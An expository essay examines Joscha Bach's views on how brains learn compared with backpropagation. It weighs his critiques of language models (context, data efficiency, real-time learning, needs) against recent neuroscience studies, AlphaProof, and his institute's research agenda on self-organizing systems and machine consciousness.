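Mark Harnett, who led the work, draws the contrast used in the noise argument. In MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026), he says that learning from broadcast chemicals such as dopamine works but is inefficient, because all the neurons get basically one signal. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a single shared reward drives all learning. It fits an approximate gradient and Bach's directional messages equally well.

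Other results make the dendrites harder to interpret. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, trained mice to lick one of two spouts in response to a sound, then moved both spouts to the right. On trials that called for the right spout, the median share of trials in which a mouse aimed right but touched the left spout rose from 6% to 42%. Only some of these errors led to a corrective movement, so the researchers could separate the error from the correction. Activity in the outermost dendrites was associated with the correction, not with the error alone. Such a signal could still help the mouse learn, since a correction indicates what it should have done, but it isn't the plain error signal that the simplest theories describe.

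Brain scans of the human visual cortex provide more direct evidence against literal backpropagation. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* reports that gradients from artificial networks predict brain activity, but that their arrangement in space and time doesn't match what a biologically plausible version of backpropagation would produce. This doesn't rule out other approximations, because a brain with a different objective from the artificial network would have different gradients.

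### More than one rule in a single neuron

In a 2025 study in Science, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama of the University of California San Diego looked directly at synapses. *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the researchers trained mice for two weeks to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. One fluorescent sensor showed when a synapse received a chemical signal, and another showed activity in the receiving neuron.

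Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours. Those on the basal dendrites, nearer the cell body, strengthened when they were active as the neuron fired, much as Hebb had proposed. When the researchers stopped some neurons from firing, their basal synapses no longer strengthened, but their apical ones still did. So a single neuron uses at least two learning rules, only one of which depends on the neuron's firing. The study covered one type of neuron in one region of the mouse brain.

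In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says the discovery fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. That seems too strong, because the two rules describe which synapses grow but not how a synapse comes to grow when its growth helps the mouse press the lever. The result favours Bach insofar as it shows learning from local events, with different rules in different places. It doesn't exclude a gradient, because if feedback has already shifted a neuron's firing in a useful direction, a rule that depends on firing can change the synapses in a useful direction too.

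### Neurons with goals of their own

Neurons with purely local goals can also learn useful tasks, at least in simulation. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) introduced "infomorphic" neurons, each of which adjusts its weights to maximize a goal defined by the information in its own output. The neuron receives two classes of input, R for the data and C for context. The method divides the information they provide about the output into information unique to R, information unique to C, redundant information available from either, and synergistic information available only from both together. If R and C are independent coin flips and the neuron outputs whether they match, neither flip alone helps predict the output, so the whole bit is synergistic. If R and C are the same coin flip and the neuron copies it, the bit is redundant.

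A goal gives each kind of information a weight. A neuron that favours redundancy, for instance, picks out features of the data that agree with the context, which is useful if the context contains the right answer. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) found that local learning generally seems to need three signals: the data, a relevance signal that helps a neuron filter the data, and a signal from other neurons that helps the neurons divide up the work. On classification tasks, networks with all three performed comparably to networks trained with backpropagation.

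This is the closest of these results to what Bach describes. It shows that neurons can learn a shared task without an error passing back through the whole network, but it doesn't show that real neurons learn this way. The method also still depends partly on a global objective, because the relevance signal has to reflect the task and the researchers systematically optimized the settings of the neurons' goals. In a brain, evolution might have optimized those settings by favouring animals whose cells had local goals that happened to produce useful behaviour together.

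## What Bach says today's AI lacks, and how the claims have held up

Bach's criticisms of present AI don't depend on whether brains learn by following gradients. Even if they do, language models could still lack something important. Language models could also do well without self-organization, even if brains need it. The dates of his remarks matter because the models have changed a great deal since he began making them.

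### A memory of two pages

In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bach called GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, "amnesiac". It could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, a little over two pages. Anything before that had no effect on what it wrote next, so its text eventually lost coherence. Bach was still impressed by the model, which could add three-digit numbers, and he thought it wrong to say that it couldn't deal with meaning at all.

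Bach didn't think a longer input was the answer. People's working memory is small too, he said, probably a few thousand bits, but they choose what goes into it. Someone reading a book can recall an earlier page, take another book from the shelf or ask somebody. Bach wanted a system that built its own working memory this way. He also thought the network should probably be recurrent, meaning its output feeds back into it. It would also need, he thought, discrete operations such as program synthesis, which is writing a program to solve the problem at hand.

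Backpropagation has trouble with discrete operations. If a network chooses between two programs, a small change to a weight usually doesn't affect the choice, so the slope is zero, and at the point where the choice flips, the slope is undefined.

Developers have since supplied much of what he asked for, mostly by adding things around the network. Models accept far longer inputs. AI agents, language models that work through a task in many steps, can search documents, keep notes, and write and run programs. The programs run outside the network, so no gradient has to pass through them. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also feeds its output back into its input. This is a kind of recurrence, but it goes through text, whereas Bach had in mind connections inside the network.

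### The 2023 criticisms and the concession

By 2023 Bach's list had changed. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models have no real-time contact with the world, which makes it hard for them to observe their situation. He said they also don't learn as they go, have trouble staying coherent, and have no needs of their own. He also thought they used far too much data and computation. He called them "brutalist" because they brute-force thought by imitating cases where people have thought.

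Bach also saw no proof that language models can't become generally intelligent, and he suspected that the gaps in contact, learning and coherence were "solvable without a technological revolution". A longer context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) could hold the events of a day. If that wasn't enough, the system could keep a database and learn what to fetch from it. If the database was full by evening, the system could train the larger model on its contents overnight and start the next morning with an empty database. Bach thought people might do something similar, since two people who disagree deeply often have to sleep on it, perhaps more than once, before they can revise all the beliefs that depend on the disputed one.

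François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that these models only interpolate between things they have seen. Bach wasn't convinced. He said that people also learn to reason largely by reading what others wrote about reasoning, and that even Aristotle got only about 80% of his logic right. He asked what would be missing if a model could extract all the dimensions of human thought from the internet.

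Much of his objection is therefore that the method is inefficient and ugly. He compared it with chess, for which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had described two strategies: making a long, careful plan, as people do, or searching through as many moves and replies as possible. The comparison is good, but it gives little reason to expect language models to fail, since computers came to beat people at chess by searching.

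A year later, on Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, Bach said he expected artificial general intelligence to use a different algorithm from the transformer. He suspected that intelligence can take a much sparser form that needs far less data to get started. One of his reasons was that a transformer is "not its own meta algorithm." Nobody discovered the transformer by having one in their head, he argued, so the human mind must contain something more elegant. This argument is about how people came to invent transformers, so it doesn't settle what a trained transformer can do.

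Bach then gave a counterargument based on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks that learn well enough, from enough data, end up with similar internal structure. To reproduce what a person says in every situation, a network might have to reproduce much of what causes the person to say it. In that case, a transformer could learn to be intelligent even if its basic mechanism isn't what makes minds intelligent. Bach acknowledged that he might be wrong and that intelligence might just be a matter of scaling.

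His 2026 remarks change the emphasis more than the position. Talking to Rutt in February, he used a different argument of Chollet's, that applying a skill isn't itself intelligent. He suggested one could call a chess computer "just a toaster that is able to play chess", whereas a person who meets chess for the first time can work out what it is. In Into the Impossible's *The Cognitive Scientist Who Says You Don't Exist*, an interview that seems to date from later that spring, he described intelligence as the ability to make new models, including in situations unlike any before. The benchmark that interests him most is whether a mind can understand how it works, and he said nothing stops an AI from doing this. He also sounds enthusiastic about present systems in the show notes to The Vance Crowe Podcast's *Joscha Bach on AI, Religious War, and Cyber Animism* (2026), where the host paraphrases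 him as saying that a $20 monthly plan gives anyone "a thousand Einsteins".

### Wild ideas and a strict checker

A suggestion Bach made in 2023 now looks rather good. He proposed raising a language model's "temperature" until perhaps 90% of its output was nonsense and 10% was viable, then using a prover to pick out the viable part. He thought creative people do much the same.

Temperature controls how adventurous a model is when it picks the next token. If the model gives the tokens probabilities pᵢ, a temperature T changes them to

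pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, so the unlikely candidate appears two and a half times as often. Most of the extra variety is useless, but a reliable checker can filter it out. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one that works. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the twenty, if any, is right.

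Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success for a similar combination. It used a language model and reinforcement learning to search for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean.

This is evidence that a system built on a language model can do hard mathematics without bodily needs or a nervous system that organizes itself. It therefore supports Bach's concession more than his criticism. It is also a favourable case, because every step in mathematics can be checked, unlike most of what people do in a day.

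### Why people need less data

Bach's complaint about data has held up better. He pointed out in 2023 that engineers can build a system that learns by matching 800 million pictures with their captions, and he doubted that a human nervous system could do this. A person looking at one picture a second for sixteen hours a day would need about 38 years just to see them all.

Bach thinks people can learn from less data because they see the world as a continuous stream. Suppose a ball ten pixels wide moves one pixel to the right across a plain image of 100 by 100 pixels. Only about 20 of the 10,000 pixels change. A viewer who expects the scene to stay much the same can ignore the rest and attend to the movement. When someone turns a cup, the continuous stream also shows that the different views are of the same cup. Shuffled photographs lack this clue, so a network has to find the connection by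 comparing a great many examples.

He adds that people filter early, taking in only what makes them more coherent and looking for patterns as soon as possible, while a network takes in data it can't interpret until it has gathered a huge amount of statistics. But a learner that takes in only what fits can miss evidence that it is wrong. The argument from continuity doesn't have this problem, and it doesn't require self-organization either, since an ordinary network can learn from video by backpropagation.

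The gap is large for text too. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million by the age of twenty. A model trained on ten trillion words gets nearly 70,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn from sight, touch and action, and evolution has given their brains a good start. The model also ends up with far more knowledge, as Bach acknowledges. He says people have a much smaller body of knowledge, which they have built more deliberately.

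Bach's complaint about computation is separate, and he has worked on the problem at Liquid AI, a company founded by MIT researchers. Its networks use differential equations to describe the function they compute, so each unit can express more. He told Manifold that such a network, given the same data and loss, learns functionally the same model but can run on much smaller hardware. This would reduce the computation needed but not the data, and engineers would still train the network from outside. The podcast MLST describes him as an advocate of smaller models that can reason from first principles.

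### Perception, consistency and learning on the job

Bach said in 2023 that a language model would have difficulty with perception and motor control, and would have to work with other models that stay in contact with the world. Driverless cars already have such contact. Based on the company's statistics, Rutt said Waymo's cars handle traffic about five times better than people, though only within heavily mapped areas. The cars perceive and react from moment to moment, although they were trained beforehand, so a system can have real-time contact with the world without learning in real time.

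In 2024 Bach said on Manifold that "true machine perception has never been done", because systems still learn from data made for people, at frame rates that suit people. That seems too sweeping, since Waymo's cars also use laser and radar measurements, which aren't made for people to watch.

The trouble with coherence may come partly from small errors that add up. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred. Real errors aren't independent, and an agent that checks its work can recover from some of them, but a small error rate can still look like incoherence in long tasks.

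Bach's claim about real-time learning has changed least. In February 2026, Rutt told Bach that language models are "entirely static". He said that chatbots can remember earlier conversations only through "little cheats on the side", and that online learning remains a challenge for the field.

How much this matters depends on what a memory can do. Suppose someone teaches an AI agent a new card game. The agent can write down the rules, note which moves lost and read the notes before the next game, which is useful learning that requires no change to its weights. But a person who plays for a month also learns to see at a glance which hands are promising, and this frees their attention for other things. A network would probably have to change its weights to get that from practice.

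Overnight training would change the weights, but by the usual procedure. Training only on the day's events could undo earlier learning, as a step on one example did in the two-weight network. Engineers could mix in older material, which would make the new experience part of another batch. Reinforcement learning is a bigger change. Developers now reward models for answers that pass a check, so the models no longer learn only from text that people wrote, though backpropagation still works out how each weight should change.

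The gaps that have narrowed since 2021 did so because of longer inputs, tools, checkers, more computation and new training objectives, none of which required cells that train one another. Bach had conceded that this was possible. That concession has held up better than his suspicion that the more interesting kind of general intelligence would need different algorithms, though the suspicion may still prove right.

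### Machines without needs

Bach's point about needs is harder to test. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that hundreds of physiological needs, probably dozens of social ones and a few cognitive ones ultimately direct human behaviour. A language model's structure comes from imitating the internet, not from the needs of a being that has to survive. He called such models golems with "nobody home" that carry out a task until some condition is met. A model might, for example, say something shocking to a child because it doesn't know who is talking to whom.

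In his 2021 interview he had described an agent as a controller that generates its own set points, or target values. A thermostat has a target too, but someone else chooses it. An AI agent that books a flight may set itself smaller targets along the way, but its main goal still comes from the user. A reward in training isn't quite a need either. It shapes the model's habits, whereas hunger grows until the animal eats, and meanwhile competes with thirst and fear.

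Engineers could give an agent variables that behave like needs, as Bach did in MicroPsi, but it is unclear whether this would make the agent more intelligent. Bach's example of the child doesn't settle the question, since a model could learn to recognize a child without having needs. AlphaProof's results suggest that some very demanding work doesn't require needs. They might matter more for a system that has to look after itself for years without instructions, but people would also have most reason to be careful with such a system.

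### Starting with a cat

Bach said in 2023 that he would like to build a small system, like a cat, with limited resources that people can control, and study how it comes to notice itself in real time. He would start from scratch, using principles of self-organization, rather than adapt a language model, because a language model gives the builder too much to begin with and it is hard to remove any of it.

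His reasons come partly from child development. He says an infant first builds a model of the world and only later a personal self that lives in it. He suspects that this takes more than following gradients in response to stimulation, because the infant has to experiment and sometimes reason. A cat is a good model because its behaviour is hard to wire in by hand. He told Rutt that training forces the parts of a Waymo's model to agree, while the cells in a cat's brain have to reach agreement among themselves.

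He doesn't insist that AI copy biology, however. Brains seem to put effort into synchronizing their cells, and he says a computer with synchronization built in might have an advantage that engineers shouldn't give up. He also wondered whether a transformer might be enough if its loss rewarded short-term coherence instead of next-token prediction. In another conversation with Rutt, quoted in *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence annotated*, he said a machine might never need consciousness like ours, because there may be other ways to "brute force the same thing".

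Bach's institute is pursuing the self-organizing approach. Deep Tech Week lists its research directions as theory, multi-agent systems, neural cellular automata and request confirmation networks, in which units send other units requests to confirm parts of a pattern or plan. A neural cellular automaton is a grid in which every cell repeatedly updates itself using a small neural network whose only inputs are the states of that cell and its neighbours. Such grids can grow a shape from a single cell without a central controller. But researchers commonly train the small network by backpropagation, which sets the update rule from outside the grid. To fit Bach's account fully, the cells would have to learn the rule themselves.

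CIMC says its white paper describes the architectures it is exploring, the empirical signatures it would look for and the limitations of current approaches, including language models. The paper is a research agenda, and CIMC announces no experimental results in its summary.

*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) contains the institute's most specific proposal, a system with two layers. The lower layer is a cellular automaton, a row or grid of simple cells that all follow one fixed rule. It serves as a miniature physical world. The upper layer is a network of small neural models, each of which observes part of the automaton, tries to predict it and exchanges messages with the others. Fitz expects this exchange to produce a shared model, and eventually the system's model of itself.

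Rule 30, one of the automata he mentions, shows why the observers might have something to say to one another. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value is

left XOR (centre OR right)

where OR gives 1 if either value is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. A single 1 in a row of zeros becomes 111, then 11001, and soon a pattern with no known shortcut for predicting it. An observer that sees only three cells can work out the next value of the middle one. It can't work out the left one, because that depends on a cell just outside its view. A neighbouring observer can see that cell, so a message of one bit would remove the uncertainty.

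Fitz proposes measuring four aspects of what develops: how much the parts depend on one another, what share of the predictions refer to other predictions, how long internal patterns last, and whether changes in the system's model affect what it does next. These measurements are more definite than anything Bach has said about coherence in his interviews. They would not by themselves show that a system was conscious, and someone who rejects the theory could accept all of them.

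The work is at an early stage. Fitz calls the paper a roadmap for a long-term programme and leaves fuller development of its formal approach to later publications. The abstract reports no experimental findings. A useful early experiment would compare three systems on the same automaton with the same amount of data: observers that can exchange messages, observers that can't, and a single network trained by backpropagation. If the communicating observers learned the most, Bach would have a kind of evidence for his approach that his interviews don't provide.
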